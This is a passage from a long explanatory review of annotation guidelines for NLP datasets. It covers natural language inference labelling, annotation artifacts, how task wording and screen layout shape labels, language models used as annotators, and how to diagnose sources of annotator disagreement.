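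The two sides agreed that "entailment" was not the best name for the task. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), Manning was among the critics who thought the name was wrong because the task was so far from the linguists' definition, and Zaenen and colleagues preferred "textual inference".

Kalouli and colleagues say that the field never formally settled the argument, but that the makers of large datasets have leaned towards natural annotation. Manning himself wrote the SNLI paper with three co-authors. They still needed a rule about whether two sentences describe the same event, and they supplied one by asking workers to imagine a photo.

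### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Manning's proposal works only if untrained people mostly recognise the same inferences. For some tasks nobody expects such agreement. People disagree about which social media posts are hateful, for example, so a dataset's makers have to decide whether to record the disagreement or override it.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) name the two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

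A company that moderates posts needs prescriptive labels because it wants a model that applies its policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them for the same purpose. Prescriptive guidelines also let outsiders read the view behind the labels and object to it. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how groups differ in what they find offensive, or a company that wants to estimate how many of its users would accept a model's decision.

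When annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the dataset's makers can find out which and correct it. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators may disagree because they sincerely hold different opinions or because one of them clicked carelessly, and the makers can't tell which from kappa.

Writing prescriptive guidelines requires knowledge of the subject and the data, and choosing one view can override a minority's. Descriptive annotation needs dozens or hundreds of people per item if the labels are to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. They think choosing neither approach is the worst option, because the labels then represent neither a population's opinions nor a single policy.

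To show the contrast, they ran an experiment in which 60 crowd workers in the UK each labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts came from an older hate-speech dataset, and its three original annotators had split two to one on each. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a brief definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

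| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive question, brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive question, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 74%, but chance agreement was about 67% because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. The chance figure is derived from the kappa of 0.20 as (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20).

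The control group matters most for NLI because its instructions resemble SNLI's. The group's instructions presented the task as having right answers but defined those answers in one sentence. Its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal feelings did, and the two groups did not disagree on systematically different posts. Asking for objective judgements without detailed criteria therefore had no measurable effect. The improvement would probably not be the same size on ordinary posts, since Röttger and colleagues chose posts that people had already disagreed about.

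SNLI's instructions mix the two approaches. "Definitely true" suggests that there is one right answer, while "what you know about the world" leaves each worker to decide how much knowledge to bring in. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset makers to aim for one approach or the other. Choosing an approach for each gap in the guidelines would be more flexible. For example, the makers of an NLI dataset could set a rule for when to treat two sentences as describing the same event, but ask for personal judgements of how likely something is, as long as they documented which labels came from the rule.

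### What better guidelines achieved

Kalouli and colleagues have spent several years trying to improve NLI labels by improving the instructions. In a 2019 experiment, 12 graduate students relabelled 224 pairs from SICK in both directions, with three students for each direction. The new labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases. The students agreed about 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. It is unknown whether they agreed more than the original annotators did, because only the majority labels were available for the original annotation.

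Agreement depended heavily on the kind of pair. It was 77% when the two sentences were easy to read as about the same thing and 62% when they weren't. It was 60% for pairs that contained loosely defined words and 77% for the rest. Kalouli and colleagues sorted the pairs into these groups after a first look at the students' answers. This may have exaggerated the contrast, though they don't think it did.

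The order of the sentences mattered too. All 12 students agreed that a dog sprinting in the water entails a dog running in the water. In the other direction, three chose entailment and nine chose neutral. Kalouli and colleagues suggest two rules that could settle this pair. Guidelines could tell annotators to be strict about word meanings and choose neutral, or to be lenient and choose entailment. But nobody can list every such pair of words in advance.

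Their later comparison of three sets of instructions included pairs they expected to be clear-cut. On these, the agreement score was 76.7 with detailed guidelines, 72.1 with SNLI's wording and 50.8 with brief definitions. Yet the students given only brief definitions found the task easiest, rating its difficulty at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.95 for the detailed guidelines and 2.14 for SNLI's wording. They probably didn't notice how many decisions they were making. Kalouli and colleagues conclude that the results rule out Manning's case for annotating as naturally as possible. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three students per group. Manning could also reply that sorting sentences under the headings "entailment" and "contradiction" is not a natural task to begin with.

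The most thorough attempt was the 2022 study, which relabelled all 9,927 pairs in SICK. Five logic-based programs labelled every pair, and the researchers kept the original label if enough of the programs gave the same one. The five authors labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years. They began with 345 practice pairs, discussed every disagreement and wrote new guidelines where needed.

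Some of their rules worked well. They ignored differences in tense. If a word was ambiguous, they chose the meaning that made the sentences match, so they read the "sheet" that somebody is folding as a sheet of paper when the other sentence mentioned paper. They labelled "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" a contradiction, assuming that both sentences describe the same walk.

Kalouli and colleagues couldn't agree on a satisfactory single label for other cases, such as whether surfing a big wave entails surfing a huge wave, or whether cooking a breaded pork chop entails frying it. They conclude that no guidelines could be specific enough to remove all such disagreement. A rule could have produced a label for the wave, but they object that either label would misrepresent people who reasonably read the sentence the other way.

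More demanding guidelines don't necessarily make different people interpret a task alike. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) adapted four sets of guidelines for finding arguments in text from earlier studies, and had people apply each set to the same 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. The least demanding set required only an opinionated claim, while the most demanding also required the sentence to contain evidence that clearly supported or opposed a position on the topic. The researchers recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. One person from each group labelled each sentence under each set of guidelines, so every sentence received 16 labels.

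Under the least demanding guideline, the groups marked similar shares of the sentences as arguments. Under each of the others, the shares differed significantly by gender and politics, and conservative men marked the most. But agreement between groups was low even under the least demanding guideline, so people were marking different sentences at about the same rate.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the guidelines doesn't explain the differences between groups. Some of the extra requirements contained words such as "clearly", which annotators have to interpret, so their backgrounds may have had more influence. The experiment can't confirm this, because the four guidelines differ in many ways. But it shows that a dataset maker who adds requirements should check how different kinds of people apply them.

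Sometimes annotators disagree although the definition seems to give one right answer. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) studied complement coercion, in which a sentence implies an action without naming it. For example, "I started a new book" implies reading or writing. The researchers collected book sentences that named the action, deleted the action to make the premise, and kept the full sentence as the hypothesis. Workers then said whether the two sentences described the same event and, if so, whether the hypothesis added information. A different event counted as contradiction, the same event with added information as neutral, and the same event without it as entailment.

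Only experienced workers with a perfect score on a qualifying test could take part, but kappa was still just 0.24 on the 76 pairs, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier NLI projects, and the researchers stopped collecting data. Three workers gave three different labels to a pair whose premise was about a young man who "finished his case" and whose hypothesis was that he finished pleading it. Someone who imagined a lawyer would choose entailment, while someone who imagined a man packing a briefcase would choose contradiction. Elazar and colleagues think neutral is arguably correct because both readings are possible, but they also think people struggle to see a second reading once they have settled on one. The researchers agreed just as poorly when they labelled some of the pairs themselves, so carelessness among workers can't fully explain the disagreement.

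The questions may have contributed, because they don't specify whether naming an implied action counts as adding information. A worker who understood that Max was eating his burger could still wonder whether "finish swallowing his burger" added anything to "finish his burger". A clearer question would help with that doubt, but it wouldn't help with the briefcase example.

### The remedies and their costs

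Adding a rule works best when annotators can apply it without much interpretation. "Ignore differences of tense" is easy to follow, but "be strict" leaves annotators to decide how strict to be. Each rule also makes the guidelines longer and affects pairs that nobody had in mind when writing it. For example, a rule to assume that a walking man and a walking woman are the same person produces consistent labels, but the assumption is plainly wrong on a busy street.

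A dataset's makers can instead filter out the inputs that cause trouble. SICK's makers removed named entities and expressions of time before anyone labelled the sentences. Kalouli and colleagues set aside 71 ungrammatical pairs and 41 that made no sense, because annotators might mentally correct them in different ways. Filtering takes little work, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a model in use will still receive the kinds of input that its training data left out. The pairs that Kalouli and colleagues set aside also stayed in the dataset, and when the team later evaluated models, it gave every unlabelled pair the label neutral.

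Changing the label set preserves distinctions that a single label would lose. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, propose splitting the neutral label in two. A pair is a true neutral if the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a conflicting neutral if there are strong reasons for both. One of their examples depends on which way two embracing people are facing. In an ordinary hug they face in opposite directions, but if one holds the other from behind they face the same way.

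Nighojkar and colleagues knew of no NLI dataset that asked annotators which of these two kinds of neutral they meant, so they used agreement as a substitute and counted neutral pairs with low agreement as conflicting. This is a rough measure, since three votes for neutral and two for entailment are no evidence that anyone saw a contradiction. They trained five language models with several sets of four labels. The models did better when the fourth label came from splitting neutral than when it covered every pair that annotators disagreed about. Splitting entailment or contradiction in the same way also beat the general disagreement label, so the result is stronger evidence against that label than for splitting neutral.

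Kalouli and colleagues propose giving each pair separate labels for logical and common-sense inference. The inference that people on a beach are near the sea would be labelled entailment under common sense, because they usually are, but neutral under logic, because lakes have beaches too. Zaenen and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2005 that distinguished more kinds of inference. Researchers still use the resulting labels. For example, *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) discusses how systems perform on the logical and common-sense versions of SICK.

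Nighojkar and colleagues object that "strictly logical" has no clear definition, so the proposal only moves the difficulty from one term to another. An example from Kalouli and colleagues supports this objection. They say that their strict guidelines justify labelling "A man is dancing" and "A man is speaking" as a contradiction, while common sense would label the pair neutral. Yet a man can speak while he dances, so the pair is neutral under the strict possible-worlds definition.

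Training annotators can help where written rules don't. In one project that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues drew on, two experts reached a kappa of 0.72, while two non-experts reached about 0.4. Elazar and colleagues also recommend training, and suggest having workers discuss their answers to hear each other's readings, but they did not test either idea. Trained people cost more and label less, and if they learn an unwritten convention in conversation, later users of the dataset won't know about it.

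With any of these remedies, it helps to know how annotators reached their answers. Kalouli and colleagues collected written reasons, which showed that students had misunderstood the rule about shared reference. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording, with each label, which guidelines the annotator relied on. If the annotator can't find one to cite, the guidelines probably don't cover that item.

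### Revising an SNLI-style instruction

Suppose a picture archive wants a program to reject false captions by comparing each new caption with a trusted caption of the same picture. The staff start by adapting SNLI's wording for labelling, so annotators decide whether the new caption is definitely true, might be true or is definitely false.

The archive doesn't want to reject a caption just because it mentions another part of the picture, so the staff add two rules:

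- The trusted caption is accurate but may leave things out.
- If a person, animal or object in the new caption could be one from the trusted caption, assume that it is, and that both captions describe the same moment. If it couldn't be, assume that it is something else in the picture.

They try the new instruction on pairs that have caused trouble before, and on a few that haven't.

| Trusted caption | New caption | Earlier label | Label under the two rules |
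|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is carrying a bag. | A woman is not carrying a bag. | neutral | contradiction |
| A young boy in a field of flowers carrying a ball. | dog in pool | contradiction | neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Two sumo ringers are fighting. | A man is riding a water toy in the water. | contradiction | contradiction |
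| A woman holding a boombox. | A man holding a boombox. | contradiction | neutral |
| A group of people is on a beach. | A group of people is near the sea. | entailment or neutral | entailment or neutral |

The labels for the bag and the dog change in the way that would suit the archive. The sumo pair remains a contradiction because the man on the water toy could be one of the wrestlers, so annotators must assume that he is. Kalouli and colleagues wanted this pair labelled neutral.

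The new rules no longer make the boombox pair a contradiction. A man can't be the woman in the trusted caption, so the rules treat him as somebody else who may also be holding a boombox. But Kalouli and colleagues use this pair as an example of a clear-cut contradiction, and the archive would want to reject a caption that turns the woman into a man. The staff can correct this with a third rule, adapted from the one for the walking man and woman: if both captions describe the same action, assume that the same person is doing it. This restores contradiction for the boombox pair and changes nothing else in the table. However, the archive will sometimes reject a true caption, because some pictures do show a man and a woman doing the same thing.

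None of the rules settles whether the beach pair is entailment or neutral. The staff could add a rule that annotators should assume every beach is by the sea, but they can also leave the choice to the annotators, because the archive rejects only false captions and would accept this one with either label.

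## How annotators fill the gaps that remain

The picture archive's staff can let their annotators decide how to label the beach pair. Without a rule, annotators tend to copy the examples in their instructions, adopt time-saving methods, and answer differently depending on how the question is presented on screen.

Much of the evidence comes from datasets whose workers wrote the texts as well as the labels, as SNLI's workers did. Guidelines for such datasets leave open what to write. Two workers can write quite different sentences and both label them correctly, so this freedom isn't strictly a gap, but it affects which cases the dataset contains and therefore which labelling rules would give different labels on its examples.

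### Copying the examples

Crowd workers usually get a short task description and a handful of examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested whether workers copy the form of those examples. They read the examples in the instructions for 14 English datasets, most of them for question answering, and looked for repeated phrases of two or more words. They merged near-identical phrases, kept the most frequent one for each dataset, and searched the finished data for it.

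One of the datasets, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. Workers who wrote its questions about the duration of events saw three examples, including "how long did Jack play basketball?" All three used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the duration questions in the dataset. On average across the 14 datasets, 72.7% of the instruction examples followed the most frequent pattern, as did 60.5% of the collected data. Sometimes the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the examples. In Quoref, a dataset about coreference (two expressions referring to the same thing), questions like "What is the name" made up 36% of the instruction examples and 57% of the training questions.

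These figures alone don't prove that workers copied the examples, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students each wrote five questions per task from the same instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. People often use "how long" without prompting, but the examples made it much more common. The students had less reason to rush than a crowd worker with hundreds of questions to write, so people probably imitate examples even when they gain little from it.

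The pattern affected models less when their training data also included questions without it. Parmar and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones. Smaller models trained on only the questions with the pattern, from seven of the datasets, averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. With all the training data, the averages were 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models had smaller gaps.

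The most extreme case was DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset whose typical question asks how many yards or touchdowns there were. A model trained only on such questions scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the others. With the full training data, it did slightly better on the others than on the typical questions. The gaps that remain in other datasets could also exist because questions without the pattern are harder.

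A single word can spread in the same way. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied conversations in which one person played a digital assistant and asked another about their taste in films. The assistants' guidelines contained 324 words, 20 of which were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of the users repeated it in their first reply.

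Hansen and Søgaard then trained BERT, a widely used language model, to recognise sentences that express a preference, and replaced "like" in the test sentences with other phrases. Using "love" lowered F1 by only a quarter of a point. The worst of the four replacements, "am out of this world passionate about", lowered it by 5.3 points, from 79.1 to 73.8, though few people use that phrase. At least part of this drop came from the model relying too much on the word "like", because the score recovered to 78.2 when they swapped some of the "likes" in the training data for unrelated phrases such as "get a kick out of". The same change helped much less on sentences from Reddit, where the score rose from 65.9 to 67.5, so most of the difficulty there had other causes.

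They also compared conversations about booking cinema tickets, collected with two sets of guidelines that listed the details in different orders. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines put it first and 57% when they didn't. The film came up before the cinema in 88% of conversations under one set and 86% under the other, perhaps because people tend to choose a film first regardless of their instructions.

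Imitating examples can be reasonable, because they are often the only guidance on a case, as the example of the pets on the couch was for SNLI's workers. But workers can't tell which features of an example its author meant them to copy.

### Quick ways to write a sentence

SNLI's workers wrote three sentences for every caption, so a method that worked on any caption saved them a lot of thought. To look for traces of such methods, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the other sentence, a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right for about 34% of SNLI's test pairs and 35% of MNLI's. Theirs was right for 67.0% of SNLI's pairs and 53.9% of MNLI's, and for 52.3% of a second MNLI test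 set made from kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The result is zero if the word appears with the label as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but two thirds of the hypotheses containing "nobody" are. The fraction in the brackets is then 2, so its logarithm is positive.

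Words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction, because a worker can make almost any caption false by denying part of it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". "Sleeping" also works for most captions, since someone who is asleep can't be doing what the photo shows.

Vague words became signs of entailment because a worker who replaces "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least", gets a sentence that must be true whenever the caption is. For the caption in which the bamboo seller was talking to two men, a worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For neutral sentences, workers often added a detail missing from the caption, such as a purpose. One wrote that the woman was selling her sticks "to help provide for her family".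 Added details also make a sentence longer. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

No single word predicts the label for many examples. Of the five words most typical of contradiction, none appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MNLI's. The classifier did well by combining many weak clues, which suggests that workers used many methods.

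These findings are better evidence about workers' effort than about gaps in the guidelines. A worker who writes that nobody is on the dock has followed the instructions and produced a correct contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that these clues don't make individual examples wrong. They also inferred the workers' methods from word counts, without observing or questioning anyone. Workers may have copied some of the clues from SNLI's sample answers, which include "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Word counts can't distinguish copying from saving time, and "outdoors" may also be common because photos are often taken there. An experiment that gave different workers different sample answers could show how much they copy.

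Saving time is indirectly connected to gaps in the instructions. If workers stick to safe sentences, the finished dataset has few cases that the instructions leave undecided and many in which a crude, unwritten rule about negation gives the right answer, so the labels partly support that rule.

The better NLI models of the time seem to have picked up such rules. Gururangan and colleagues tested three, which scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on SNLI. They scored 92% to 93% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but only 69% to 73% on the pairs it had got wrong. The models must have used the premises to some extent, or they would have done far worse on the second group. Those pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to verbal clues.

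Deleting the easy pairs could introduce a new clue. If the dataset's makers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, and a model could learn to treat it as a sign against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### The wording and layout of the question

Dataset makers can also influence labels without changing any definition. Some of the best evidence comes from work on discourse relations, the ways one sentence relates to the next, such as giving a reason or drawing a contrast. Often no word like "because" marks the relation, and most crowd workers don't know the linguistic terms for it, so researchers have to ask indirectly.

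*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung et al., 2023) compared two ways of asking workers how the sentences in about 1,200 pairs were related. With one method, workers inserted a connecting phrase such as "as a result". With the other, they turned one sentence into a question that the other sentence answered, starting from a ready-made opening such as "What is the reason". Ten workers labelled each pair with each method. After the researchers discarded labels with a single vote, the two methods had at least one label in common for about 88% of the pairs, but produced exactly the same set of labels for only 6%.

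Part of the difference comes from the phrases each method offers. "Despite this" fits into most places, so workers who inserted phrases used it too often. The question method had no question for the kind of result that "considering this" expresses. In speeches from the European Parliament, 36% of the sentence pairs that got "conjunction" (the second sentence just adds something) from the question method got "result" from the insertion method.

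Pyatkin and colleagues also found a gap in both sets of instructions, which didn't specify that the relation had to hold between two whole sentences. In one pair, a speaker says that he agrees with a Mr Pirker, and that this is probably the only time he will if they vote on the Ludford report. He then adds that it is going to be an interesting vote. Workers using the question method asked what gives more details on the vote, which made the second sentence a detail of the first. Somebody who considered the whole first sentence could choose "result" instead, because the lack of agreement makes the vote interesting.

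The connecting phrases misled workers in a different way. In one example, the first sentence explains that a semiconductor junction is created when a crystal has two differently treated regions, and the second describes what such junctions are used for. Many workers inserted "as a result", which makes sense within the first sentence but doesn't connect it to the second. The same omission from the instructions therefore tended to produce "detail" with one method and "result" with the other.

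This is direct evidence about a gap, but the overall counts are harder to interpret. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't assign workers to the two methods at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or patience. The phrase method had 199 workers, who spent about seven minutes on 20 pairs. The question method had 43, who spent about 20 minutes and earned more per batch.

The choice of method also affected trained models. On the parliamentary speeches, a model trained mainly on labels from the inserted-phrase method matched 47% of that method's majority labels, but only 29% of the question method's. Changing the method generally reduced accuracy more than changing the kind of text did. Workers using the question method agreed with each other slightly less, so their labels may also have been harder to predict.

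Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, could compare how the same people labelled under two task designs. They started from a corpus of about 6,500 pairs for which workers had typed any connecting phrase they liked. Three years later they had the corpus labelled again using a list of 28 phrases, and 91 of the original 199 workers took part. Workers chose "result" and "conjunction" about twice as often when they could type freely. The tendency was similar among labels that the same worker had given to the same pair.

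Workers who have to think of a phrase seem to settle for a common one, even though a rarer relation may also fit, and this makes them agree more often. The most popular label for a pair got 51% of the votes on average when workers typed freely and 40% when they chose from the list, so the higher figure partly reflects a shared default. Everybody typed first, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of experience. A list can also lead people to choose relations that aren't there.

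### One annotation screen in five versions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning annotators to one of five versions of the annotation screens. They recruited 917 Americans to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets, and gave everyone the same definitions and examples.

| Version | Offensive | Hateful |
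|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Because annotators were randomly assigned to versions, the layout must have caused the larger differences, but the experiment doesn't establish how. Annotators with both questions on one screen could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the options together may also have made them think harder about the difference between them. In the last two versions, annotators went through all their tweets twice and may have been bored the second time. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and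 regretted not having a sixth version with the boxes in the opposite order.

The definitions contained a gap that could have made the layout matter more. They described offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but the examples included tweets presented as both, so an annotator could tick one box or two for a hateful tweet. Annotators would notice this conflict more easily with both boxes on the screen than when the only question was whether the tweet was offensive. This would fit the low figure for offensive language in the one-screen version, but haste could also explain it.

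Kern and colleagues trained separate BERT models on the labels from each version. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate on a test set that combined all five versions. Its accuracy, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. It also disagreed most with the other models about individual tweets. But models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so they had not learned five clearly different tasks. Each model had still learned something slightly different, which somebody who downloaded only one of the datasets could not notice.

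### Default labels from language models

Many projects now use language models as annotators. Models don't get bored or tired, or rush through a batch for pay, so if one overuses a convenient label, there must be another reason.

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had four models label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. For unclear comments, the guidelines set default labels of "other" for topic, "neutral" for sentiment, and "no" for both hatefulness and sarcasm. Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines. The table gives the number that received each default label.

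| Default label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful: no | 454 | 491 | 489 | 490 | 474 |
| Sarcastic: no | 465 | 488 | 498 | 493 | 467 |

The rule covers what to do with an unclear comment but not how unclear it has to be. Three of the models seem to have used a much lower threshold than the humans did. Pramanik and colleagues call this label collapse and attribute it to the instructions. The instructions can't be the full explanation, because Claude had the same ones and used "other" and "neutral" less than the humans did. The comparison with humans is also slightly uneven, because the models' prompt included an extra instruction to prioritise neutral labels "where appropriate".

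High raw agreement between the models hid the problem. More than 96% of their sarcasm labels were "no", so they nearly always agreed, but kappa was about zero because they rarely agreed on which comments were sarcastic. Models trained on these labels reached 96% accuracy on sarcasm but were poor at detecting it.

A default label can also be used for too few cases. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 apply a published codebook (social scientists' term for annotation guidelines) to news reports of political violence in Pakistan. One of the codebook's 12 categories, "other", was mostly for whatever didn't fit the rest. Llama used "other" for only 42% of the reports that human coders had put there, and labelled 30% of those reports assassinations. The codebook required an assassination to be deliberately targeted, but a clarification also seemed to include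 any body found with bullet wounds.

Tai and Li rewrote both entries. They gave "other" its own conditions and limited "assassination" to reports indicating that somebody had singled out the victim. With the same model and settings, the F1 for "other" rose from 42.9 to 53.5 on reports they hadn't used for the diagnosis, so the new wording caused the increase.

In a second codebook, for statements about European summits, Llama overused the default category, "descriptive", which is for statements that give nobody credit or blame. One rule put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do in this category, while another allowed a speaker to claim credit for future actions. A statement could satisfy both rules, and Llama often chose "descriptive". Rewriting the rule helped Llama, but a second model, Gemma, did not make the same gains on new statements. A revision written for Gemma then made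 Llama perform worse. Tai and Li therefore recommend testing any change on the model that will do the labelling.

Models may also fill a gap with the usual meaning of a word. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes a model that used human guidelines to mark disease names in medical texts. The model skipped disease mentions that specified gene names and often got "tumor" wrong, because it applied a different definition of disease from the project's.

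People would make some of these errors too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models apply identical codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. The students could not discuss difficult cases. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement improved among the students and between students and models.

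Human coders can usually discuss difficult cases, but their decisions don't always get into the codebook. Tai and Li point out that the original coders of the summit statements reached an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect) after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language model is in the same position as the independent coders unless someone writes down what the original coders learned.

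## Finding the gaps in annotators' disagreements

Annotators who meet to discuss difficult cases often find gaps that nobody noticed while writing the guidelines. Dataset makers can also look for these gaps where labels disagree, because annotators often decide a case differently when no rule covers it. But annotators also disagree because one of them misread a sentence, the sentence has two meanings, or they hold different opinions, and a new rule doesn't help with all of these.

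### Five sources of annotation problems

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They trace problems with labels to five sources, which call for different remedies.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions. | A tired worker overlooks the word "not". | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them out |
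| Ambiguity | The instructions do not determine the label. | Two sentences report sinkings in different oceans. | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information. | The whole premise is "profit rather". | Process the data again or filter them |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions. | Annotators judge whether a joke is offensive. | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
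| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator supplied the label. | A language model answers a survey of human preferences. | Filter annotators |

Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean a gap in the instructions. A sentence with two meanings is a different problem, and fits better under "impossibility" if nothing in the text favours either meaning. For example, an annotator can't tell from "he finished his case" alone whether the man is a lawyer.

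One interviewee described a gap in a project on gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so the team had to decide whether to count a repeated remark about a woman's sexual desires once or three times. The team chose to label longer passages because they expected this to improve agreement, but they could then no longer count the repetitions. The interviewee thought that hearing a remark five times has more impact than hearing it once.

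Choosing the wrong remedy can be unfair to workers and fail to reduce disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that managers often treat all labels with low agreement as errors and reject the work without paying for it. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of workers will disagree too.

Slips are the easiest to identify, because people usually take them back. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026). *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) gives figures for 498 of the pairs. The annotators had given more than one label to 333 of these, and they later judged at least one label to be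 an error on 117 of those. So about a third of the disputed pairs contained a slip, though many of those may also have had a real disagreement.

Harvey and colleagues recommend asking annotators to label some items again later. They suggest that this can distinguish gaps in the guidelines from subjectivity, presumably because people who are guessing will change their answers more than people with an opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. However, retesting is better at finding slips than gaps, because an annotator who always assumes that two sentences describe the same event will give the same answer both times and look like someone with a firm opinion.

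They also suggest a "cannot annotate" option, to separate gaps in the guidelines from items with too little information. VariErr had a similar option, "I don't know", which its annotators used 331 times. But annotators may choose it because they can't understand the text or because no label seems to fit, as when the hypothesis is a question. A box where annotators can give their reasons would help to distinguish these cases.

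Which labels annotators confuse can also help reveal a gap in the guidelines. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of sentiment in Setswana political discourse, found that annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other two labels in every batch. In later batches, kappa fell because they began to confuse all the labels more. Tired or careless people make all kinds of mistakes, so the general increase suggests declining care. The steady confusion between "negative" and "neutral" must have another cause. The paper attributes it to indirect criticism, which falls between stating a fact and expressing a feeling. Guidelines without a rule for indirect criticism would produce the same pattern.

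Some items have more than one of these problems. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave something unstated, gives the example of tweets that contain several claims. Annotators label these tweets differently partly because the tweets are tiring to analyse and partly because the annotators disagree about which argument is soundest. A rule about which claim to annotate could reduce both kinds of disagreement without changing anyone's view of the arguments.

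Real differences of opinion are the hardest to identify from the labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) quotes a finding that practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from labels that broke the instructions. It points out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average may belong to the community under discussion and know more about it than the other annotators.

### Ten kinds of disagreement about sentence pairs

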